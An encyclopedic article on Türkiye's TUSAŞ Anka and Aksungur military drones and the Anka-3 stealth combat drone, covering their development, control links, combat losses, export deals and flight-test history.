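# The TUSAŞ Anka drones and the Anka-3 unmanned combat aircraft

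## The aircraft and how they are flown

Anka is a family of military drones from TUSAŞ, Türkiye's state-controlled aircraft maker. The older models are propeller-driven MALE (medium-altitude, long-endurance) drones that can fly for about a day at up to roughly 30,000 feet. Turkish forces and several foreign buyers use them for surveillance and, since 2018, for strikes on ground targets. The Aksungur is a larger, twin-engined relative. The Anka-3 shares much of the older drones' electronics, but it is a jet-powered, tailless flying wing designed from the outset for unmanned combat. It first flew on 28 December 2023. TUSAŞ intends it to serve as a loyal wingman, a combat drone that flies missions with a crewed fighter and is directed by the fighter's pilot. It would fly with KAAN, a fighter TUSAŞ is also developing. Whether the Anka-3 has done this yet depends more on how it has been controlled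 than on its airframe, and TUSAŞ's control system is best understood through the older drones.

### The maker and its owners

The Turkish state founded TUSAŞ in 1973 to reduce its dependence on foreign arms. The company's English publications use the name Turkish Aerospace. According to Turkish Aerospace's *About Us*, a Turkish-American joint venture to build F-16 fighters followed in 1984, and Turkish shareholders bought out the foreign ones in 2005. The company now employs about 16,000 people.

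Turkish Aerospace's *Sustainability Report 2025* (2026) describes the company as a subsidiary of the Turkish Armed Forces Foundation and an affiliate of the Defence Industry Agency, the government's arms-procurement body. The Foundation owns 54.49%, the Agency 45.45%, and the Turkish Aeronautical Association 0.06%. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan chairs the Foundation's trustees, and Haluk Görgün, who heads the Agency, chairs the Foundation's executive board, according to SAHA Expo's exhibitor entry *TSKGV*. Because the Agency buys the drones, owns nearly half of the company that makes them, and shares a leader with the majority owner, its announcements that an aircraft has passed a test provide little independent confirmation of the company's claims. Its statements about orders and deliveries carry more weight because it is a party to those deals.

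### From the first Anka to the Aksungur

TUSAŞ began work under a December 2004 development contract. FlightGlobal reported that the early plan was for a 1,300 kg drone that would fly in 2009 and a 3,500 kg one that interested the air force. The smaller design became Anka. TUSAŞ did not fly a drone of the larger size until the Aksungur, more than a decade later.

The first Anka left its hangar on 16 July 2010 and flew on 30 December. At the roll-out, AIN (2010) gave its full weight as 3,300 pounds (about 1,500 kg), a third of it fuel, and its endurance as 24 hours. The first three test flights ended in crash landings, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish SSM to purchase Anka UAV*, and three successful flights followed before the government announced that it would buy ten aircraft. Another prototype crashed in September 2012, days into the acceptance tests, which the programme finished with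 other airframes in January 2013. Shephard Media's *Anka UAV completes test flight programme* reported that on the penultimate flight an Anka stayed up for more than 18 hours in winds of up to 45 knots and kept its data link out to 200 km. TUSAŞ presented this as the drone's full endurance, though the figure at the roll-out had been 24 hours.

The firm order came on 25 October 2013. Shephard Media's *Turkish Anka purchase confirmed* reported that it covered ten aircraft for about $300 million, with delivery between 2016 and 2018.

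By then TUSAŞ was already working on a second version. Anka-A had a camera turret; Anka-B could also carry a synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along the flight path and, unlike a camera, works through cloud. Daily Sabah's *TAI delivers 2 more Anka drones with longer range to Turkish navy* (2021) reported that the radar on the navy's Ankas gathers images from above cloud and measures the position and speed of moving targets. Accounts of Anka-B's first flight disagree between 2014 and January 2015. The later date is right, since Defence Turkey's *ANKA Block B Makes its Maiden Flight* (2015), published within weeks of the flight, gives 30 January 2015. The earlier date may come from a 2013 Shephard Media report that development should end in 2014.

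Anka-S, the production version, added satellite control. Its new airframe first flew on 5 December 2015, while TUSAŞ was still producing some of the electronics, according to Defence Turkey's *The New Airframe Design of Anka Accomplished the Maiden Flight* (2016). Airforce Technology dates the first flight to September 2016, perhaps because it counts from a more fully equipped aircraft. The first system passed its acceptance tests and two aircraft reached the air force around the start of February 2018, according to a TUSAŞ statement in Daily Sabah's *Two new UAVs delivered to Turkish Air Forces* (2018). Some later histories date the first deliveries to 2017, which was the plan reported in Quwa's *Turkey will begin receiving Anka-S drones in 2017* (2016). The air force had eight aircraft by October 2018, when a government committee approved 16 more Anka-S and six Anka-B, C4Defence reported.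 TUSAŞ also built Anka-I for the National Intelligence Organisation, with receivers that intercept communications and radar signals.

The Aksungur combines the Anka's control systems with a new TUSAŞ airframe that has two engines and a twin-boom tail. Janes reported that it first flew on 20 March 2019, for 4 hours 20 minutes, and took off and landed automatically. Crews can fly it from the Anka's existing ground station, FlightGlobal reported that spring. The navy received its first Aksungur in October 2021.

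The weights, payloads and endurance figures below are TUSAŞ's own, from the Turkish Aerospace product pages *ANKA*, *AKSUNGUR* and *ANKA III*. The Anka page covers the type as a whole and doesn't list the Anka-S separately. Yaylali (2023) describes the Anka-3's engine as a low-bypass turbofan, a type common in fighters.

| | Anka-S | Aksungur | Anka-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum take-off weight | 1,700 kg | 3,300 kg | 7,250 kg |
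| Payload | 350+ kg | 750+ kg | 1,700 kg |
| Endurance | up to 30 hours | up to 50 hours | 10 hours |
| Engine | one diesel piston engine | two diesel piston engines, about 170 hp each | one low-bypass turbofan |
| First flight | 5 December 2015 | 20 March 2019 | 28 December 2023 |

An aircraft cannot reach its maximum endurance while carrying its maximum payload, because fuel and payload compete for the same take-off weight. The Turkish Aerospace sales flyer *AKSUNGUR* (2021) gives the Aksungur's endurance as 50 hours, but 12 hours for an attack or maritime mission with 750 kg aboard. The same flyer lists a ceiling of 40,000 feet and two PD-170 engines from TUSAŞ's engine subsidiary, TEI. In 2019 the aircraft was flying on German engines. TUSAŞ later reported that it first flew with the PD-170 in November 2023 and first climbed to 40,000 feet on that engine in April 2025, and that its longest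 flight on it so far is 41 hours. A TUSAŞ brochure can therefore include a figure years before a flight confirms it, and Anka-3 is much earlier in its testing than the Aksungur.

### Ground crew and take-off

An Anka crew works from a shelter on the ground. The 2010 system consisted of three aircraft, a control station, a data terminal that handles the radio link, a separate station for studying the images, the landing equipment and a generator. The control station had two consoles that AIN called switchable, presumably meaning that either operator could take over the other's work.

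The drone takes off automatically and has two independent ways of finding its position precisely enough to stay on the runway. One is a ground radar that tracks the aircraft. The other is differential GPS, in which a receiver at a known point on the airfield measures the error in the satellite signals and the drone applies the correction. TUSAŞ has also duplicated the flight computers, the flight-control sensors and the actuators that move the control surfaces, so that one failure need not bring the aircraft down.

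The autopilot follows the route and holds the drone in a loiter pattern over the area of interest. During the January 2013 tests, the crew spoke to air traffic controllers through the drone's radio, and the data link carried the voices between the drone and the ground station.

### How far the radio reaches

The aircraft receives commands and sends back pictures over two encrypted line-of-sight links, one of which is a backup. A line-of-sight link is a direct radio connection, and signal strength and the curve of the Earth limit its range.

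The second limit is easy to calculate. From a height *h* above a smooth globe of radius *R*, the horizon lies about √(2*Rh*) away. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, so they reach a little beyond the visible horizon, and engineers allow for this by pretending that the Earth's radius is a third larger than it is. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, each end of the link then contributes 4.12 times the square root of its height:

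d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

With a ground antenna 10 m high, the radio horizon is about 197 km for a drone at 2,000 m and about 407 km for one at 9,144 m (30,000 feet). TUSAŞ gives the range of Anka's link as 250 km or more. The horizon reaches 250 km when the drone is at about 3,300 m. Below that height, the Earth blocks the signal before the drone reaches the radio's stated range. Above it, the stated range is the tighter limit, so a drone at its ceiling can't use the extra 150 km of clear view.

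A drone that drops to 1,000 m to get beneath cloud has a horizon of only 143 km, so if it is 200 km from its ground station, it loses its direct link on the way down. The 143 km figure assumes smooth ground, and mountains shorten the distance further. A relay station can carry the signal around them. AIN mentioned this option in 2010, when the Turkish requirement did not yet include satellite communications.

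The satellite link removes the problem by sending the signal over the hills. TUSAŞ quotes ranges of more than 2,500 km for Anka and more than 5,000 km for the Aksungur, and at such distances fuel and the satellite's coverage area matter more than hills do. In its announcement of an April 2018 delivery, quoted by C4Defence, the Agency described the drones as "controlled from the satellite". However, the satellite only relays signals between the aircraft and the person controlling it from a console on the ground.

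Controlling the drone by satellite adds a delay. If the satellite is in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, as is usual for such links, a command takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach the drone, and the picture showing its effect takes as long to come back. That hardly matters when the drone is circling at 20,000 feet, but it would matter a good deal to someone trying to land it by hand. The link also adds equipment that could fail, including the terminals on board. Daily Sabah says CTech, a Turkish firm in which TUSAŞ holds shares, makes these terminals under a project that began in 2014.

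### Sensors, weapons and the way home

Over the target area, one operator works the camera turret, which has daylight and infrared channels and a laser. The landing gear retracts so it does not block the view. Nearby troops can watch the same picture on a portable terminal.

An armed Anka can carry guided bombs, laser-guided rockets or anti-tank missiles. To use a laser-guided weapon, the operator finds the target on the screen, holds the laser on it and releases the weapon, which steers towards the reflected light. The aircraft keeps itself steady and on course throughout. A person chooses the target and decides whether to fire, and none of the automatic functions that Turkish Aerospace describes for Anka covers either task.

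If the link to the ground fails, the drone is supposed to fly back to its base and land automatically, or make an emergency landing at the nearest airfield if it cannot reach home. The Aksungur has the same provision for a total loss of its links. According to UAS Vision, an Anka prototype that crashed 4 km from Eskişehir on 27 September 2012 had been flying for two hours and was at 10,000 feet when it reportedly lost contact with its ground station. TUSAŞ mentioned only a technical failure still under investigation, in a statement carried by Hürriyet Daily News' *Unmanned air vehicle ANKA fails final test*. Perhaps the link failed and the return procedure did not work. Or perhaps another fault, such as one in the power supply, disabled both the link and the aircraft, in which case no return procedure would have helped.

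A normal landing uses the same radar and differential GPS as the take-off. TUSAŞ demonstrated such a landing at night on 22 January 2013, two days after the start of the 18-hour flight.

### Automatic flight and autonomy

Almost everything the drone does without help in this sequence is automatic flight, meaning it carries out steps that people fixed in advance. The autopilot corrects for gusts and the landing system adjusts the descent, but neither determines where the aircraft goes or why. Autonomy is the ability to choose among actions in response to events without a person deciding each one. A drone can be autonomous in one task and not in another. It might choose its own route around a storm but have no part in selecting targets, so calling a drone autonomous is of little use without naming the task.

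The return after a lost link is close to the border between automation and autonomy, because the aircraft starts it without human approval at the time. But if engineers programmed a single response in advance, the aircraft chooses nothing. The emergency landing is harder to classify. A drone that compared several airfields and picked the best one for its fuel and the weather would have a narrow kind of autonomy in navigation, but one that looked up the nearest airfield on a stored list would not. TUSAŞ does not explain which of these Anka does.

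TUSAŞ itself uses the word "autonomous" far more loosely. Battle Updates (2015) reported that when Anka-B first flew in 2015, the company announced "a wide degree of autonomy", meaning that an autopilot had handled take-off, landing and much of the flight between them. The product pages for Anka and the Aksungur both list "Fully Autonomous Operation", although both drones rely on operators to set the mission's purpose. TUSAŞ states that Anka-3 shares its avionics architecture and ground segment with these two aircraft. It also says the jet's first flight was carried out "fully autonomously", which could mean only that the aircraft followed a stored route and landed automatically.

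## Combat use and exports of Anka and Aksungur

The Anka's first operational mission was a four-hour observation flight over Elazığ province, in eastern Türkiye, on 5 February 2016. Turkish forces were then fighting the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, in the east and south-east, and later flew the drones in the same conflict in Syria and Iraq. The aircraft was probably an earlier version than the Anka-S, which the air force had not yet received. Another Anka had crashed in the south-east in December 2013, so the type may have been flying near the fighting well before its official first mission.

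### The first strikes

Türkiye used Ankas in Operation Euphrates Shield, its first large ground operation in northern Syria, which began in August 2016. It also used them in most of the cross-border operations that followed, including the capture of Afrin in early 2018, the offensive in north-east Syria in October 2019 and several campaigns against the PKK in northern Iraq.

Sources disagree about when an Anka first fired a weapon in combat. According to one account, an Anka first did so during Operation Olive Branch, the Afrin campaign, using a MAM-L, a small laser-guided bomb from the Turkish company Roketsan. The campaign began on 20 January 2018, and Afrin fell in March. But the Defence Industry Agency did not announce until 17 August that the Anka-S had completed its first live-fire tests, which also used the MAM-L. According to the agency, an Anka-S carried out Türkiye's first satellite-controlled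 strike that same month.

August is the better-supported date, because the Agency was buying the aircraft and made its announcement at the time. A strike in the Afrin campaign would also mean crews used the bomb in battle months before the Agency announced the end of the Anka-S's first live-fire tests with it. The earlier date can't be ruled out, since air forces sometimes rush weapons into use and an older Anka could have fired first. More likely, someone credited Anka with a strike by the Bayraktar TB2, a smaller drone from the private Turkish company Baykar, which carried the same bomb in the same campaign.

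### Idlib and Libya in 2020

On 27 February 2020 an air strike killed more than 30 Turkish soldiers in Idlib, the province in north-west Syria where Türkiye was supporting rebels against the Russian-backed government. Türkiye responded with Operation Spring Shield, in which Anka-S and TB2 drones attacked Syrian government forces alongside artillery and F-16s. Some experts judged the drones a tactical turning point, but that judgement covers both types, not the Anka-S alone. The drones' contribution is also hard to separate from that of the artillery, because a drone can find a target that a howitzer then destroys.

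The Libyan war is better documented, since a panel of experts monitors the UN arms embargo on the country. The internationally recognised government in Tripoli was fighting the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east, and Türkiye stepped up its support for the government at the end of 2019. According to the panel's report, United Nations (2021), Haftar's forces had until then easily shot down the government's TB2s with Russian-made Pantsir air defence systems. Türkiye then brought in frigates, anti-aircraft missiles and guns, jamming equipment and military advisers. When the government went on the offensive in late March 2020, TB2s and "probably" Anka-S drones watched the battlefield for it.

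The panel called Turkish technology decisive in Haftar's defeat in western Libya, but that judgment covered the whole package, and Anka's part in it is uncertain. The same report's well-known passage on weapons programmed to attack without a data link to an operator concerns the Kargu-2, a small one-way attack drone from another Turkish company, STM, and similar weapons. It is not evidence that an Anka ever selected its own targets.

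On 19 April 2020 a combat drone came down at Alwhaska, near Misrata. Haftar's forces claimed to have shot down an Anka, while sources on the government side identified the wreck as a Wing Loong II, a Chinese drone that Haftar's side used. The panel agreed with Haftar's forces that it was an Anka and listed it under that date as a Turkish transfer to the government's forces in breach of the embargo, with confidence above 80% based on images of the wreckage. The listing does not establish who brought the aircraft down, or whether its operators were Turkish or Libyan.

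### Losses

The table lists the main reported losses on operations.

| Date | Place | Aircraft | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2020 | near Dadikh, Idlib, Syria | Anka-S | Syrian air defences, according to Syrian reports |
| 1 March 2020 | near Saraqib, Idlib, Syria | Anka-S | air defences, according to Syrian reports |
| 19 April 2020 | Alwhaska, near Misrata, Libya | Anka | Haftar's forces claimed it; the UN panel supports the identification |
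| 23 May 2020 | Tarhuna, Libya | Anka | air defences of Haftar's forces |
| 5 October 2023 | Hasakah, north-east Syria | Anka-S | a US F-16; the Pentagon announced it |
| November 2023 | northern Iraq | Aksungur | crash, cause unclear |
| May 2024 | Qandil Mountains, Iraq | Aksungur | the PKK claimed it |
| August 2024 | Kirkuk, Iraq | Aksungur | an Iraqi army Pantsir system |

The American case is unusual because Turkey and the United States are NATO allies. According to the Pentagon, the drone had entered a restricted zone and come within half a kilometre of US troops. The loss therefore suggests a failure of coordination between allies. It is weak evidence of how the Anka fares against an enemy's air defences, and the other cases are more useful for judging that. An Anka cruises at about 200 km/h, too slow to outrun a missile or a fighter, so it depends on height, jamming or the absence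 of modern defences to survive.

The losses are also the clearest public evidence that the Aksungur has served in combat. The aircraft that crashed in November 2023 belonged to the navy but was in northern Iraq, far from any sea, so the navy was presumably lending its drones to the campaign against the PKK. The navy's Aksungurs also have a maritime role. In October 2022, Türkiye reportedly sent some over the Aegean to search for Greek submarines by dropping sonobuoys, which are floating microphones.

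### Which drone carried out a strike

The public record is more reliable about the Anka's losses than about its successes. When a drone crashes, the other side can photograph the airframe, but a successful strike leaves a crater and bomb fragments. Because the Anka, the Aksungur and the TB2 can all carry the MAM-L, investigators on the ground can often establish that a strike was Turkish but not which aircraft made it, and many reports refer only to "a Turkish drone". Comparing the Anka with the TB2 by their ratios of successes to losses would therefore be meaningless.

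Stronger attribution requires evidence tied to the individual aircraft, such as an operator's statement, video from the aircraft's own camera with the display data intact, or a flight track that matches the strike's time and place. The Agency's announcement of the August 2018 strike is evidence of the first kind, but the Agency part-owns the manufacturer.

Human rights organisations and UN investigators have reported civilian deaths from Turkish drone strikes in northern Syria. Where the reports do not identify the aircraft, the deaths can be counted as part of the toll of Türkiye's drone campaign but cannot be attributed to the Anka or Aksungur specifically. The lack of a confirmed case involving a particular model does not mean that it has harmed no civilians.

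Turkish crews have flown these drones in several wars, and by TUSAŞ's count the Anka had logged more than 90,000 flight hours by March 2021, presumably mostly in surveillance or training. The company had built more than 100 Ankas by February 2024. Türkiye has kept using and buying the Anka despite the losses, which suggests that its forces find it useful. However, the state has a stake in TUSAŞ, so the forces are to some degree a captive customer.

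### The foreign buyers

Foreign governments have more freedom to buy elsewhere, so their orders are in one respect a better test of the drones. The table lists the known deals; a dash means no figure is available.

| Buyer | Model | Number | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | Anka-S | 3 (later reports: 5) | about $80 million | signed March 2020; operating since November 2021 |
| Indonesia | Anka | 12 | $300 million | ordered February 2023; first delivery September 2025 |
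| Malaysia | Anka-S | 3 | MYR 423.8 million | signed May 2023; operating since June 2026 |
| Kazakhstan | Anka | 3, plus 30 for local production | – | signed 2022; 3 delivered |
| Algeria | Anka | 10 | – | on order |
| Algeria | Aksungur | 6 | – | ordered October 2022 |
| Uzbekistan | Anka | – | – | TUSAŞ announced a sale in January 2025 |
| Uzbekistan | Aksungur | – | – | reportedly on order |
| Pakistan | Anka | – | – | joint-production contract August 2021; deliveries unclear |
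| Kyrgyzstan | Aksungur | 2 | – | delivered to the border guard |
| Chad | Aksungur | 2 | – | delivered; the air force showed them in April 2024 |
| Angola | Aksungur | – | – | ordered by March 2023 |
| Egypt | Anka | 10 | – | reported contract of November 2012; lapsed |

Tunisia's purchase is the earliest with a firm delivery date. In March 2020 it ordered three Anka-S drones and three control stations for about $80 million. TUSAŞ's original system had one station for three aircraft, so Tunisia bought enough equipment to fly its drones from three separate sites. It accepted the first aircraft on 13 November 2021.

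Later tallies list five Anka-S in Tunisia, all delivered and active, although the known contract covers only three. The air force may have ordered two more without announcing it, or exercised an option in the original deal. The figure may also be an error in one list that was repeated in others. The total of five remains unconfirmed without a second contract or photographs showing five different serial numbers, so three is the safer figure for the original purchase.

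The fighting in Idlib is unlikely to have persuaded Tunisia to buy the drones, because Tunisia signed that same month and negotiations over a purchase of this size normally take much longer. Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Malaysia signed later, when the campaigns in Syria and Libya were well known, and those campaigns may have had some influence on their decisions.

The three published prices are close. Tunisia paid about $27 million per aircraft and Indonesia $25 million. Malaysia's contract was worth roughly $90 million at the exchange rate of the time, or $30 million per aircraft, the same price Türkiye agreed to pay for each of its first ten in 2013. The prices cover more than the drones. Malaysia's includes a ground station and two years of training, and Indonesia's includes support equipment, training and technology transfer. Indonesia's deal appears to be the best value, though a larger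 order also spreads the fixed costs over more aircraft.

Malaysia waited longest for its drones. The government signed the contract for three aircraft at a defence exhibition in May 2023, and Defence Minister Mohamed Khaled Nordin inaugurated them at Labuan air base, off the coast of Borneo, on 16 June 2026, according to Awani's *Sistem pesawat tanpa pemandu ANKA-S lonjak keupayaan pengawasan maritim negara* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysian military to enlist gamers to strengthen its drone capabilities* (2026) dates the purchase to 2026, apparently because it gives the year the drones entered service rather than the year of the contract.

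At the launch in Labuan, the minister said the drones would identify and follow ships in the South China Sea, so that the air force could send other aircraft straight to an intrusion instead of on blind patrols. This was expected to cost less than using fighters or large patrol vessels. Malaysia chose not to arm the drones, to signal that its posture is defensive. Whether they meet the expectations set at the launch will depend on factors such as how many hours they fly and how often they find ships that would otherwise have passed unseen.

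Mohamed Khaled was already talking in June about buying three more in a second phase. In October the minister said the government would set money aside for them, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit in *ANKA-S'e yoğun talep! O ülke 3 tane daha istiyor* (2026), and in late November The Straits Times still described the purchase as planned. These reports all refer to the same three aircraft, so a count based on headlines could easily be too high.

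Lists of buyers can also mislead by grouping TUSAŞ drones with those of other manufacturers. A Forbes analysis of August 2026, summarised in Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish drones enter fleets across Arab states*, named eight Arab countries that had acquired Turkish drones, counting the TB2, Baykar's larger Akıncı, the Anka-S and the Aksungur together. Only Tunisia and Algeria have known current deals for the two TUSAŞ types. Saudi Arabia discussed buying six Anka systems from 2013 onwards, but a Turkish official confirmed in 2017 that the talks had produced no contract. It turned to TUSAŞ's competitors instead. According to Hürriyet Daily News, it agreed in 2021 to build Vestel Savunma's Karayel-SU drone under licence, and in 2023 it ordered the Akıncı in a deal that included technology transfer.

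### Local production and the limits of a contract

Like Saudi Arabia, other countries want a share of the production work. Indonesia will receive six of its twelve Ankas from Türkiye, and the state manufacturer Indonesian Aerospace is to assemble the other six. Of the twelve, the air force will get six, the army three and the navy three. Kazakhstan's agreement provides for 30 locally produced aircraft after the first three. Pakistan's aircraft factory at Kamra was making Anka parts in 2013, and in 2021 TUSAŞ agreed with NESCOM, a Pakistani state engineering body, to produce the drone jointly.

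Local work keeps some of the money and jobs in the buyer's country, which makes a large arms purchase easier to justify. It also trains people to repair the aircraft without sending it back to the manufacturer, and gives the buyer some protection if relations with the supplier worsen. Türkiye did the same when TUSAŞ began building American F-16s under the 1984 joint venture.

A buyer's independence depends on which parts of the work it takes over. A company that assembles finished sections learns far less than one that makes the wings, and both still need engines, camera turrets and software from outside suppliers to keep a fleet flying for long. "Local production" can mean either arrangement, so the number of aircraft assembled in a country is a poor guide to what its industry can do alone.

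Egypt reportedly signed a contract for ten Ankas in November 2012 but did not receive them. The following July, the Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi, whom Erdoğan had supported, and relations between the two countries collapsed. Some accounts attribute the cancellation to that dispute, while others say the two sides never completed the deal.

Deals that go ahead can still take years to produce an aircraft. The wait from signature or order to first delivery or entry into service was 20 months for Tunisia, 31 for Indonesia and 37 for Malaysia. Excluding the Egyptian deal and counting three for Tunisia, the table lists 61 Ankas, including 30 that Kazakhstan planned to produce at home. Reported deliveries total at least ten aircraft.

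Once delivered, each drone needs trained people on the ground. In November 2026 the head of Malaysia's armed forces, General Malek Razak Sulaiman, told an interviewer that the military was considering recruiting gamers for its drone units. The general added that gaming skill would not be enough, because operators also need specialised training, knowledge of the system and an understanding of flight safety.

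## Anka-3: design, flight tests and orders

TUSAŞ designed the Anka-3 to survive air defences like those that have reportedly brought down several Ankas and Aksungurs. It is faster than the older drones, but its main protection is a shape that should keep radar from detecting it until it is close.

A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up their echoes. Engineers express the strength of an aircraft's echo as its radar cross-section, σ, which is the size of an ideal reflector that would return the same signal. The pulse weakens as it spreads out on the way to the aircraft, and the echo weakens again on the way back. As a result, the greatest range *R* at which a given radar can detect the aircraft grows only with the fourth root of the cross-section:

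R ∝ σ^(1/4)

A radar that can detect one aircraft at 200 km can detect another with a tenth of the radar cross-section at 112 km, and one with a hundredth at 63 km. Designers must therefore remove nearly all of the echo to shorten the detection range substantially, and one badly placed surface can undo the reduction.

Turkish Aerospace lists "Low Radar Observability" among the Anka-3's features but gives no radar cross-section, so for now the case for the aircraft's stealth rests on its visible features. A single cross-section figure would not be enough to show how stealthy it is, because the echo varies with the radar's frequency and its angle to the aircraft.

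### What the shape does and what it costs

The 1:7 scale model of the Anka-3 shown at the 2023 Paris Air Show was a tailless flying wing with an air intake hidden from below and a sawtooth engine exhaust (Wise and Parakala, 2023).

The Anka-3 has no upright tail fin, and its body blends into the wing. Most aircraft have such a fin, which is a large, flat radar reflector when seen from the side. Where the fin meets a horizontal surface at a right angle, the corner sends radar straight back to its source, as a bicycle reflector does with headlights. The long edges of the Anka-3's wing still reflect radar, but mostly in a few narrow directions.

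This shape makes the aircraft harder to control. A fin, like the tail of a weathervane, turns the nose back into the airflow after a gust. Without one, the flight computers have to make constant small corrections. A contributor to *TAI ANKA-3 Stealth UCAV*, a thread on the Secret Projects aviation forum, pointed out split control surfaces near the wing tips. On the American B-2 bomber, also a flying wing, similar surfaces split open on one side to create drag, which turns the nose that way. They also reflect more radar while open. Valpolini reports in *Saha Expo 2026* that TUSAŞ validated the flight-control system on a smaller jet-powered demonstrator before moving on to the Anka-3.

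The front of a jet engine is another strong reflector, and its spinning blades give the echo a distinctive flutter. The Anka-3's body shields the intake from radars on the ground, but less so from a radar on an aircraft flying above it. At steep nose-up angles, the body can also block some of the engine's air, so the layout is better suited to cruising than to hard turns. At the back, the sawtooth breaks the straight edge of the exhaust into short slanted edges, which reflect radar to either side instead of directly behind, though this probably reduces thrust slightly.

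Bombs and pylons under a wing create more corners, which an internal weapons bay hides. The bay needs doors and machinery, takes up space that could hold fuel, and limits the size of the weapons. It also makes the middle of the aircraft thicker, and drag on a thick wing rises steeply near the speed of sound. That is probably one reason the Anka-3's top speed is only Mach 0.7 (seven-tenths of the speed of sound).

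### Weapons and range

Yaylali (2023) reported that each of the two internal stations could hold 650 kg of munitions, and that the aircraft could also carry weapons under its wings when stealth was not required. TUSAŞ displayed possible loads in May 2026 at SAHA, an arms fair in Istanbul. Azman reported in *SAHA EXPO 2026* that the bay would take either eight Tolun small glide bombs from the Turkish company Aselsan or two larger guided bombs. The UAV-230 ballistic missile and the Süper Şimşek would go under the wings. For air combat, the Anka-3 would carry up to four Gökdoğan radar-guided missiles, two inside and two outside.

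TUSAŞ gives the Anka-3 a combat radius (how far it can fly to carry out a mission and still return) of 750 km with eight Toluns and 1,075 km with two Gökdoğans. Both loads fit inside the weapons bay. External weapons would add drag and shorten the radius.

Azman also gives 4.5 hours of patrol for the air-combat mission. At the 250-knot cruise speed that Yaylali reported, flying 1,075 km each way takes about 4.6 hours in total. If the patrol time is additional, the mission lasts just over nine hours, which is consistent with TUSAŞ's ten-hour endurance figure.

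The air-combat version would have a radar and an infrared search and track system, which finds other aircraft by their heat. The infrared system is especially useful to a stealthy aircraft because it sends out no signal, whereas a radar's transmissions can reveal the aircraft's position. The product page also lists aircraft carrier take-off and landing, although the Turkish navy does not expect its carrier until 2032.

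### One engine or two

The prototype flies on a Ukrainian turbofan, the Ivchenko-Progress AI-322. DefenseMirror's *Turkey's ANKA-III Attack Drone to Have Internal Weapons Bay, 1.2 Tons Payload* gives its top speed with this engine as 425 knots. Relying on a supplier in a country at war is a risk for a large production run and conflicts with the Turkish state's original aim in founding TUSAŞ. The product page mentions a turbofan without naming its maker.

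In May 2024 TUSAŞ announced a supersonic version with two TF10000 engines, which its subsidiary TEI is developing. The extra speed would let the drone keep up with the KAAN fighter, which the present Anka-3 can accompany only below the speed of sound. A supersonic version would need far more than a second engine, however, because the thick wing that makes room for the bay is a serious handicap at that speed. This proposal is separate from the larger Anka-3 that TUSAŞ is now preparing to build. Turkish and Greek reports describe that aircraft's payload but not its speed.

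### A heavier aircraft under the same name

The table shows how the published specifications have changed since the first flight. The first two columns come from Yaylali and Valpolini, and the third from Turkish Aerospace's product page.

| | December 2023 | May 2026 | Product page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum take-off weight | 6,500 kg | 6,500 kg | 7,250 kg |
| Payload | – | 1,200 kg | 1,700 kg |
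| Wingspan | – | 12.5 m | 13.1 m |
| Ceiling | 44,000 feet | 40,000 feet | 40,000 feet |
| Maximum speed | 425 knots | Mach 0.7 | Mach 0.7 at 30,000 feet |
| Endurance | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |

The speed has hardly changed, since Mach 0.7 at 30,000 feet is about 412 knots, but the weight, payload and wingspan have all grown. Adding 60 cm to the wingspan would require altering the airframe, whereas a company can raise a payload figure on paper by accepting a shorter range.

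According to *ANKA-3’ün Yeni Konfigürasyonu Üretimde* (Şencan, 2026), TUSAŞ's chief executive, Mehmet Demiroğlu, confirmed in August 2026 that engineers had revised the design after flight and ground tests and that the company had begun producing the new configuration. The payload had risen from about 1,200 kg to 1,700 kg and the take-off weight by about 750 kg, which left roughly 250 kg for extra structure, equipment or fuel. Both payload figures circulated at the SAHA fair in May, probably because some of the company's material still described the prototypes.

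Demiroğlu expected the new configuration to fly in late 2026 or 2027. The 7,250 kg weight on the product page therefore appears to be for an aircraft that had not yet flown. The lighter prototypes made the flights and weapon tests listed on the same page.

In October, *İspanyol basını Ankara'da öğrendi! "Türkiye'nin yeni uçağı daha büyük ve daha güçlü"* (Bıyık, 2026) described a new version with a payload of 1,750 kg that would be harder for radar to detect. It cited the Spanish defence outlet Infodefensa, whose reporters had visited TUSAŞ. *ANKA-3* (Δημητράτος, 2026), a Greek article from the same month based on reports by Breaking Defense and Türkiye Today, described a larger fuselage and a first flight in the first quarter of 2027. The new version is probably the same aircraft that Demiroğlu described in August, since the payloads differ by only 50 kg and the first-flight dates overlap.

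Δημητράτος also put the increase in payload at about 1.3 tonnes, which would bring the total to 2.5 tonnes. That does not fit the other reports. The figure may actually be the prototype's capacity, since two internal stations of 650 kg each add up to 1.3 tonnes.

### The tests, from first flight to internal release

TUSAŞ began developing the Anka-3 in 2022 and first taxied it in April 2023. At the Paris Air Show that June, Wise and Parakala reported that it should fly in July, but it did not fly until 28 December.

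The Anka-3's first flight lasted 70 minutes, and the drone reached 8,000 feet and 150 knots. It performed a go-around, in which an aircraft breaks off its landing approach and climbs away. The flight showed that the flight computers could control the tailless aircraft at low speed. Like most first flights, it was cautious, and the drone stayed below a fifth of its advertised ceiling and reached only about a third of its top speed.

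On 20 August 2024 the Anka-3 retracted its landing gear in flight for the first time. It had presumably flown with the gear down until then, which would have ruled out high-speed tests. Lowered gear also reflects radar strongly, so testers could not have measured how stealthy the aircraft's shape was on those earlier flights.

The Anka-3 dropped its first guided bomb in September 2024. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's Anka-3 combat drone heads to next trial phase* (2024) reported on the 20th that the drone had an Aselflir 500 camera from Aselsan. The weapon was an ordinary bomb with a Teber-82 guidance kit from Roketsan. Turkish Aerospace's English page states that the drone "hit the target out of 12 attempts". This is almost certainly a mistranslation rather than a record of eleven misses, because in Turkish to hit something "from the twelve" means to hit the bullseye. The page also says the drop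 took place on the aircraft's 12th sortie. If that number is right, the prototype had flown little more than once a month.

The production aircraft may carry a different camera from the prototypes. The Aselflir 500 is a turret, which usually sits outside the aircraft's skin and adds to its radar echo. For strike missions, TUSAŞ now plans to use Toygun, an Aselsan targeting system designed to fit inside an airframe. Radar measurements of a prototype with an exposed turret would not apply directly to the later aircraft.

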